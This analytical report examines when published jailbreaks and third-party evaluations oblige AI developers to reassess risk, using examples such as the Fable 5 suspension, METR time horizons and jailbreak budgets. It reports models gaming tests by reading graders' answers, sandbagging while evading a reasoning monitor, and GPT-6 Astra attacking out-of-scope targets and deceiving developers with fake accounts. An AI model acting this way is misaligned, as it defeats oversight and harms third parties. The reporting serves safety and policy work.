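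OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to serve as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU framework. The wording therefore matters in a California court, and it is cautious. The statement that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" does not commit the company to assessing anything after release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary summary, reports firmer commitments about Model Reports.

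| Subject | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Outside findings | Red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence for "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks" | Assessments draw on "external research and data" |
| New information | Reviews some past internal releases in light of "noteworthy new information" | Records conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold" |
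| Events between regular reviews | A public model that is "significantly more capable", or an internal one that poses significantly greater risks | A material change in capabilities, or new integrations that raise risk, according to Blockport |
| Regular review | A Risk Report every three to six months | A check at least every six months on whether to update Model Reports, according to Blockport |

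Anthropic's policy also has a trigger based on what competitors do. If the company has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so. It does not promise to delay a release in the meantime.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets its capability thresholds, because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the July attack. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

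### Safety cases linked to measurements

The company's new processes include safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. A register of premises shows what a conclusion depends on. A safety case also shows how the claims support each other, so when one fails, staff can see which others may no longer hold.

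In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. By November, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. A central service checks whether each job still has permission to use the model and can cut the job off within 35 seconds.

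A safety case goes out of date unless something prompts staff to revisit it. To prompt a review, developers can link each claim to an indicator, a number they measure regularly, and set a limit beyond which the claim no longer holds. OpenAI already measures one suitable indicator, monitorability, which is how reliably its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

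Four claims that the evaluator Apollo Research agreed to assess inside OpenAI show how this could work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the claims, which concern subversion. Subversion means a model working covertly against its developer's intentions. The indicators and outside findings in the table are illustrative.

| Claim | Possible indicator | Outside finding that would undermine it |
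|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Share of sampled training tasks in which evading a check paid off | A demonstration that a common training method rewards concealment |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Rate of subversion in monthly tests | A better way to bring it out in similar models |
| Models have not attempted it in internal use | Confirmed cases per month | Cases at another company with a similar model |
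| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | Share of planted attempts that monitors catch | Evidence that models can plan without leaving readable reasoning |

If evidence undermines the claim about detection, the claim about internal use also becomes doubtful, because a count of zero attempts means little if the monitors could not have detected them.

Indicators are good at catching gradual change in things a company already measures, but poor at catching a flaw in the measurement itself. If a paper shows that models behave well only because they recognise the monthly test, the indicator will not show the problem, so somebody still has to read the paper. Some premises, such as how soon attackers give up, have no good indicator.

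A company could automatically withdraw a safety case's approval, and so stop the jobs that depend on it, whenever an indicator crosses its limit. That would take the decision away from people with a launch date to meet, but a noisy indicator would halt sound research, and staff would soon press for looser limits. An automatic restriction on the riskiest uses, followed by a human decision within days, looks like a reasonable compromise.

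### A worked calendar

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a university group publishes a prompting method that raises comparable models' scores on laboratory planning by 20 points. The company has signed the EU Code and is a large developer under New York law. It has promised in its published framework to sort outside findings within five working days and to finish any reassessment within 60 days.

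| Date in 2027 | What the company does | EU Code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Logs the paper | The "reasonable" time for an update starts, on a cautious view | The company's own 5-day and 60-day limits start |
| 5 March | Decides to reassess, and withdraws a public claim that the model is far from dangerous | | Repeating the claim could be a misleading statement |
| 10 March | Finds that its model scores 54% with the new method, and restricts detailed laboratory help | The company may keep selling the model only if the risk is acceptable | |
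| 9 April | Finishes the biology tests and the new risk estimate | | |
| 19 April | Accepts the risk with a stronger filter, approves the updated Model Report and adds the method to its framework | Five business days to give the AI Office access to both documents | 30 days to publish the changed framework |
| 26 April | Gives the AI Office access | Last day | |
| 30 April | | | Last day of the company's own 60-day limit |
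| 19 May | Publishes the changed framework and its justification | | Last day |

The company can switch on the stronger filter as soon as it is ready, because the paper triggered the update, not a change the company made. In New York, the company must check whether the new version counts as a "substantially modified" model under the company's own criteria. If it does, it would need a new risk summary by the day of release.

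The EU dates would be different if the researchers had warned the company privately. If they had sent their results on 18 January and agreed to delay publication by 30 business days, the longest ordinary delay, that period would have ended on 1 March, the day the paper appeared. The company would by then have known of the problem for six weeks, and if it finished on 19 April, it would have taken three months from the private warning.

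Without the promises in its framework, the company would have had no New York deadline for sorting the paper or reassessing the model.

### How the process fails

Vague premises cause the most trouble because no finding can contradict them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risks of its more dangerous models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, which makes the document a weak commitment. Without a specified level, a jailbreak cannot show that a filter no longer meets the requirement.

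Leaving numbers out of a policy can be reasonable because specific methods can become outdated as research moves on. For this reason, Anthropic in 2024 dropped a fixed sixfold buffer and a rule that testers should spend 1% of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities. Developers could put such numbers in the register instead, where staff can change them with a dated entry whenever the research changes.

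A register also fails if nobody is responsible for it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, responsibilities can get lost in a reorganisation. For example, a departing head of biology testing may have been the only person reading a particular group's papers. It takes little effort to assign each premise to a role and check the list whenever teams change.

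Dismissing a paper without recording the decision can cause problems later. Suppose an engineer reads a preprint in March, reasonably decides that the sample is too small, and tells nobody. In June another group repeats the result with a large sample, but the company has no note that would prompt it to look again. If the AI Office then asks about the preprint, the company cannot show that anyone considered it. An internal auditor who checks 20 randomly chosen dismissals each quarter would find most problems of this kind, including a team that dismisses everything.

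A quiet change to the threshold is the failure that outsiders find hardest to detect. If a new method lifts a model's score to 58% and the dangerous tier starts at 60%, raising the start of the tier to 70% takes much less work than a reassessment. Developers sometimes make this change in good faith, because the research that raised the score may also show that the old threshold was in the wrong place.

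Developers do not always clearly explain the changes they publish. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. In its July changelog entry, Anthropic explains that it would not treat the AI research threshold as crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Readers can assess that reasoning and disagree with it. In the May entry, Anthropic says only that the new threshold will "better track the threat model of concern", so readers have to compare the old and new texts to learn what changed. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for several versions, including the May version.

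A company that changes a threshold while a finding is pending should judge the finding against both the old and new thresholds and publish both results. If the model passes only under the new threshold, the risk conclusion depends entirely on the company's justification for the change, and the AI Office or an Attorney General will know to request that justification.

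## When a published jailbreak calls for a reassessment

A published jailbreak shows that people can get past a model's safeguards. Whether the developer must reassess the model depends mainly on how much the developer relied on those safeguards to reach its conclusion about risk, and then on how much the jailbreak lets people do and how long it keeps working.

### Whether the conclusion relies on safeguards

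Developers' frameworks usually determine whether a published jailbreak calls for a reassessment. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them, and add safeguards once a model has reached one and could enable serious harm without them. Below the threshold, developers can conclude that the risk is acceptable because the model could not help an attacker much even if it answered every question. Once a model reaches the threshold, that conclusion depends on the safeguards.

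Suppose the dangerous tier for laboratory planning starts at 60%, and one model scores 35% while another scores 70%. A jailbreak defeats the refusals of both. The first developer can still conclude that its risk is acceptable, because its model cannot do the dangerous work even when it doesn't refuse. The second developer relied on refusals to keep its risk acceptable, so its conclusion no longer holds.

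A jailbreak can still undermine a low-capability conclusion if the developer tested the model with its refusals switched on. Refusals lower test scores, so a score of 35% may understate what the model can do. If outsiders rerun the test with the jailbreak and get 62%, the developer has to reassess. It could have avoided this problem by testing a version of the model that does not refuse.

How much a published jailbreak matters also depends on how the company released the model. Measure 5.1 of the EU Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking the release and distribution strategy into account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, explains that anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove its refusals and disable its monitors, and that the developer cannot repair copies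 it no longer hosts. A company that publishes its weights can therefore rely little on safeguards. Its conclusion about risk has to rest mostly on what the model cannot do, so one more jailbreak changes that conclusion very little.

### Narrow, general and lasting jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ in what they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get answers that the company's filters block only as a precaution; narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Testers who want to count universal jailbreaks need a more precise definition. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

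When a conclusion relies on safeguards, a developer could start from the following guide. The guide is an interpretation of the Code, which does not itself classify jailbreaks.

| Finding | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Minor jailbreak | Repair if worthwhile, and a dated note |
| Narrow jailbreak that unlocks one dangerous step | Check whether that step was the attacker's main obstacle, and reassess if it was |
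| General jailbreak, repaired as fast as the developer had assumed | Count it against the safety margin and look for earlier use |
| General jailbreak with no repair in sight | Restrict the affected use and reassess |
| Evidence that a whole type of safeguard is weaker than claimed | Reassess every model that relies on it, and assess the framework |

A jailbreak that defeats a filter design shared by several companies can oblige a company to act even if nobody has attacked its own model. Suppose researchers break the same filter design at four companies, and a fifth uses it too. The fifth has good reason to think its own filter would fail, which is enough to require a framework assessment under Measure 1.3. A jailbreak that exploits one company's careless configuration doesn't give other companies the same reason to reassess.

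Developers have begun to agree on severity scales. Anthropic published a draft in July 2026 that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. The rating can go up if no near-term fix exists, or if a single output is dangerous enough by itself. The Frontier Model Forum has since released a similar draft, which scores four factors from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

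Both scales give most weight to the gain over tools that exist at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbroken model that could find it in December 2021, when by assumption nothing else could, would have earned a serious rating. Finding it today would earn zero because every scanner detects it.

A jailbreak rated zero may still call for a reassessment. The scales measure how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, whereas Measure 7.6 concerns the justification in the Model Report. If that justification is that the filters stop 99% of attempts, a jailbreak that works half the time contradicts it, even if a rival's model would have given the same help. Because the baseline moves, one powerful, badly defended model also lowers the rating of jailbreaks for all the others.

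### What tests of safeguards have found

The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but finding them now takes more effort. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get round one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It also warns that whether a model answers may be a poor guide to risk, since the answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

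These gains are uneven. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit), and attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put in. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak, or that a good result on biology also applies to its filters on hacking.

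The hours measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, and publication removes most of that effort. The first test took only 10 minutes because the tester used a vulnerability that was already public. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker could skip the seven hours. A conclusion that assumes attackers will give up before they find a jailbreak is therefore wrong for as long as a published method works.

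In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model and published the counts in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
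| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The dollar figures are the cost of searching with FAR.AI's own tools, and the organisation held some attacks back, so a zero means only that this search found nothing. Five days later, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, the company had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it continues to test the model after release.

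The two weak results matter more legally than the two strong ones. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. A Signatory with such a weakness would struggle to call its safeguards sufficiently robust, because its competitors had shown that stronger ones were feasible. Developers with better defences would not have to reassess on that account, because the problem would be specific to that Signatory's safeguards.

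Fixes for jailbreaks also need testing. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version, The Decoder reported. A developer that relies on a fix should record who retested the safeguards and how.

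Developers' own testing programmes could supply much better figures if outsiders could see the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that participants must be accepted by the company and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. The public therefore does not know how many serious jailbreaks these programmes find in a year or how long the fixes take. Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that involve hacking, is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without such an agreement and can publish after coordinating the timing.

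Under the Code, an unpublished jailbreak can also oblige a Signatory to reassess, because a non-disclosure agreement keeps a finding from the public but not from the company. Unsolicited reports can create the same obligation. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. Some companies may fear that acknowledging such a report would help someone sue them. But a Signatory that ignored one would still have received it, and would have no assessment to show the AI Office.

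### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An outside finding led to the withdrawal of a leading model in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

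According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Most of the public account comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian report relaying POLITICO, adds that the government first demanded Fable 5's withdrawal and imposed the controls when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Both sides later agreed that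 the government lacked clear tools for judging such cases.

The order rested on export law and did not enforce a duty to reassess, but the case is a good test of when such a duty would arise. The conclusion about Fable 5's risk depended almost entirely on its safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and credited Fable 5's safeguards with keeping those abilities from the public. Any credible way around the safeguards therefore needed urgent investigation.

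Anthropic investigated and concluded that the finding was minor. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit. It believes the jailbreak reached only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters block as a precaution. The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It says government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

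If that account is right, the justification for accepting the risk still held, and the Code would have required little more than a dated note. But Anthropic was grading a finding against its own product, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to grade low. The comparison with other models also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and a skilled attacker might obtain more with the same technique. A Signatory in this position should try to extend the technique to more dangerous tasks and record the attempt. If it succeeded, or if it had promised in its Model Report that the filters stop requests of this kind, it would have to send the AI Office an updated report.

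Anthropic uses "safety margin" to mean the band of harmless requests that its filters block. In the Code, the term means an allowance for error in the decision that a risk is acceptable. A jailbreak that gets answers only to the harmless requests in Anthropic's margin may therefore not reduce the margin in the Code.

### How many breaks a conclusion can absorb

Measure 4.1 requires the safety margin to allow for circumvented safeguards, and Measure 5.1 requires only that safeguards be "sufficiently" robust. A Signatory therefore does not need unbreakable safeguards, but it does need to have worked out how much circumvention there can be before its conclusion no longer holds.

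Suppose a developer expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse its model for cyberattacks. It assumes its safeguards stop 99% of them, which leaves 10 successes, and it has set its limit at 20. Researchers then publish a jailbreak that cuts the share stopped to 90%, which would mean 100 successes over a full year.

If the developer closes the gap in a week, the damage is much smaller. One week at 90% adds about 1.7 successes, so the year's total is about 12. Five such weeks would keep the total under the limit of 20, but a sixth would exceed it.

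| What happens during the year | Expected successes (limit 20) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards stop 99% throughout | 10 |
| One break, closed in a week | 11.7 |
| Five such breaks | 18.7 |
| Six such breaks | 20.4 |
| One break, closed in a week in which attempts triple | 15.6 |
| Two such breaks | 21.2 |
| One break that attackers had used for 13 weeks before publication, closed a week later | 34.2 |
| One break, open all year | 100 |

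The rate of new jailbreaks matters as much as the speed of each repair. A developer that treats every jailbreak as a separate event will find that it fixed each one within a week, but may never notice that the year's total repair time has gone over the limit. If it halved its repair time to three and a half days, it could stay within the limit with 11 jailbreaks a year instead of five.

The last rows of the table show why repair time is not the only thing that matters. Publication may attract attackers who would not otherwise have tried. Some attackers may also have known the method before the researchers did, so the developer should search its records for earlier use. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Those records would cover a month of earlier use, but not three months.

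The totals are also averages. If the limit applies to actual successes and attempts succeed independently, a developer expecting 18.7 successes has roughly a one in three chance of exceeding 20. The developer should have reassessed well before the sixth break.

### Whether constant jailbreaks mean constant reassessment

Developers object that new jailbreaks never stop appearing, so a duty to reassess after each one would never end. Anthropic made a related argument in June, saying that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks and thinks that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. The UK institute's results support both claims.

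But a developer that knows jailbreaks will come can allow for them before release. The company in the example could write in its Model Report that its justification assumes at most four general breaks a year, each closed within a week, which would bring expected successes to about 17. The justification would then no longer hold if there were a fifth break, a repair took longer than a week, or there were signs of heavier use. The company would need only to sort and log any other jailbreak as usual. If the fourth break came in June, the company would be on course for eight breaks and about 24 successes. It should reassess then rather than wait until December, because it has a duty to act once an unacceptable risk is reasonably foreseeable.

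Such a budget depends on the estimate of 1,000 attempts, which nobody outside the company can easily check. If the true number were 2,500, safeguards that stop 99% would let 25 through instead of 10, even without a new jailbreak. A developer could also set the budget so high that no finding would ever exceed it. The AI Office can challenge that, because a Signatory must justify its limit and its margin.

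In California and New York, a budget would bind a large developer only if the developer's published framework included one. Otherwise, a jailbreak would matter there mostly because of the ban on false statements, for instance if a company kept advertising a 99% block rate after learning that the true rate was 90%.

The reply works less well for the gravest risks. The example allows 20 successes because most cyberattacks do limited damage. For help with a pathogen, a developer might expect 10 serious attempts a year and accept no more than one success in ten years. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would use up that allowance even without a published jailbreak, and a single general jailbreak would exceed it. Such a developer needs protection that still works if the filter fails. OpenAI, for example, says that it reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive biological and hacking abilities for trusted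 defenders, and that it places further barriers along an attacker's path in case one safeguard fails.

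## When a third-party evaluation calls for a reassessment

A third-party evaluation is harder for a developer to interpret than a report of a new jailbreak, where the developer knows which part of its case to check. If the evaluation's result differs from the developer's own, the difference may come from the model, the developer's test or the third party's test.

### What an outside result can change

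Outside evaluators can affect a risk conclusion in three ways. They may test the same model and get a different result, perhaps because they gave it more time or looked for behaviour the developer had not considered. They may show that a test the developer relied on was faulty. Or they may invent a better method and try it on another model.

The European Commission's Code covers all of these in a single example of grounds for updating a Model Report, but in different words.

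| Outside result | Wording in the Code | What the developer should do first |
|---|---|---|
| A different measurement of this model | Developments that "for other reasons suggest" a materially inaccurate assessment | Find out why the results differ and which is closer to real use |
| Evidence that a test does not predict behaviour outside it | Developments that undermine "the external validity of model evaluations" | List every conclusion that used the test |
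| Evidence of wrong answers or scoring errors in a test | "For other reasons", as above | Correct the score and compare it with the threshold again |
| A better method | Developments that "materially improve the state of the art" | Try it on any model near a threshold |

Scoring errors have their own row because the Code distinguishes external validity from internal validity, which is a result's accuracy within the test itself. The example in Measure 7.6 mentions only external validity, so wrong answers in a test's answer key call for a reassessment only if they make the whole assessment look materially inaccurate.

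### METR's moving measure

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes skilled people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean the model can work alone for 12 hours. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, warned that many readers think the figures are more precise than they are.

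METR gives each model about 230 software tasks, usually with eight attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve estimates the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A different way of fitting the curve gives a different h from the same results.

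In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a term in its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow, which cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In the same note, METR tried other reasonable analysis choices on Claude Opus 4.6, then the top performer.

| Choice | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
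| Adjusted for errors in the estimated length of tasks | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second row correctly shows a lower horizon for a better record. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The adjustment for task length matters because METR (2026) measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

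A 20% correction should rarely force a reassessment. METR's published intervals often span a factor of two in both directions, so a conclusion that a 20% change would overturn did not account for the uncertainty METR had already reported. The correction also lowered the estimates, which helps a developer arguing that its model falls short of a threshold. It could hurt a developer arguing that its model is no more capable than a competitor's, because it affected some models more than others. A developer that cites a time horizon in a Model Report should state the method version and success rate. For example, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes at 80% reliability.

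### One conclusion under three scoring rules

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

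| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a developer's framework says that a model becomes dangerous once its horizon passes 40 hours, a working week. Under METR's usual rule, the model is below that threshold, although the top of the interval reaches it. Under either of the other rules, the model is above it. The choice of rule also changes how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

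Each rule has some merit. A model that reads the answer has not shown that it can do a week's work when there is no answer to find. But an attacker does not care whether a model follows the rules, and breaking out of a task's constraints is itself evidence of hacking skill. Excluding these attempts avoids the dispute but removes the data from several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

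METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion held because it did not depend on the time horizon. A Signatory that had cited 11.3 hours as its main reason for the same conclusion would have needed another justification.

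Developers' own test results can be just as sensitive to scoring rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical biology, each with a threshold based on experts' scores. On one of them, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. This change raised the number of tests on which Astra crossed the threshold from two to three. OpenAI used the stricter rule and treated the model as High risk. Developers would help regulators by reporting results under both rules. Otherwise, an outsider who later applies the other rule will appear to have made a new finding.

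### Faulty tests and better methods

Errors can stay in a popular test for years. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was one of the most widely quoted measures of AI models when Gema and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. They checked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of the whole set contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or more than one correct option. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors.

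MMLU is a general test and not a basis for conclusions about weapons, but errors like those in its answer key would make a model look less capable than it is on a safety test. If a fifth of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that really gets 70% of the questions right would score about 56%, below a dangerous tier that starts at 60%. A threshold based on experts' scores on the same questions gives some protection, since the wrong key lowers their scores too.

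The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes the agent's measured capability and how fast the field appears to progress. Testing with a higher cap is a better method and doesn't prove that earlier results were wrong, but a developer that tested its model under a low cap should rerun at least the tests that came closest to a risk threshold.

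A more worrying possibility is that a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra did this under instruction, so the result does not show that it underperforms on its own. Similarly, the UK institute found that Astra followed constraints on what its written reasoning could contain in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol, though it did not test whether the model actually evades monitors. Still, a developer that relies on reading its model's reasoning to trust low scores would need other evidence for a model like this.

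### GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside the permitted scope

On 28 September 2026 the UK institute published a test of what Astra does when it has permission to attack some systems but not others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use) against targets outside the scope of its task. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

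The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this. The institute tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity switched off. Astra may have detected signs of the simulation and behaved differently. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. But when the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

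Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra had received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour and Sol 73. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports these counts and points out that good behaviour in those tasks does not establish good behaviour everywhere. The institute found the opposite ranking in security testing. Both results can be true, because ordinary coding gives a model few reasons to attack anyone, but OpenAI's comparison cannot support a claim about security testing.

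Whether this calls for a reassessment depends on which protection the risk conclusion relies on. According to the institute, OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so a conclusion that relies on them largely stands. But the system card describes alignment, meaning the model's own disposition to behave as intended, as "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer. A conclusion that relies mainly on alignment has lost some of its support. The card also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which makes it more difficult to rely on monitoring instead.

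OpenAI's public response is difficult to trace. On 9 September, before the institute's post, OpenAI amended the card to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card's change log runs to 29 September, the day after the post, and no entry mentions the institute's finding. OpenAI may have considered the result before release, since the institute had tested a pre-release version and the card includes other tests by the institute. If so, the finding belonged in the original Model Report, and its publication would not have triggered an update. Other developers had no advance notice. For them, the test is a better method they could try on their own models.

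A second result shows that an impressive score can require less of a developer. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol never did. But a setup error had let the models reach internal systems from the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no human defenders were watching the network and that some of its Windows protections were off.

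OpenAI had already placed Astra in its Critical tier for hacking, so its conclusion assumed a capability of roughly this kind. According to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. This is a good answer if those safeguards hold. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought the result mattered more for everyone else, and warned organisations that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

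### A trial that found little benefit

New evidence can also suggest that a model is less dangerous than its test scores imply. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

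This result does not prove that the models give no help, because so few people succeeded that the trial could hardly have detected a difference. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Detecting it reliably would take about 320 people in each group. The researchers also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than two and a half times as many successes.

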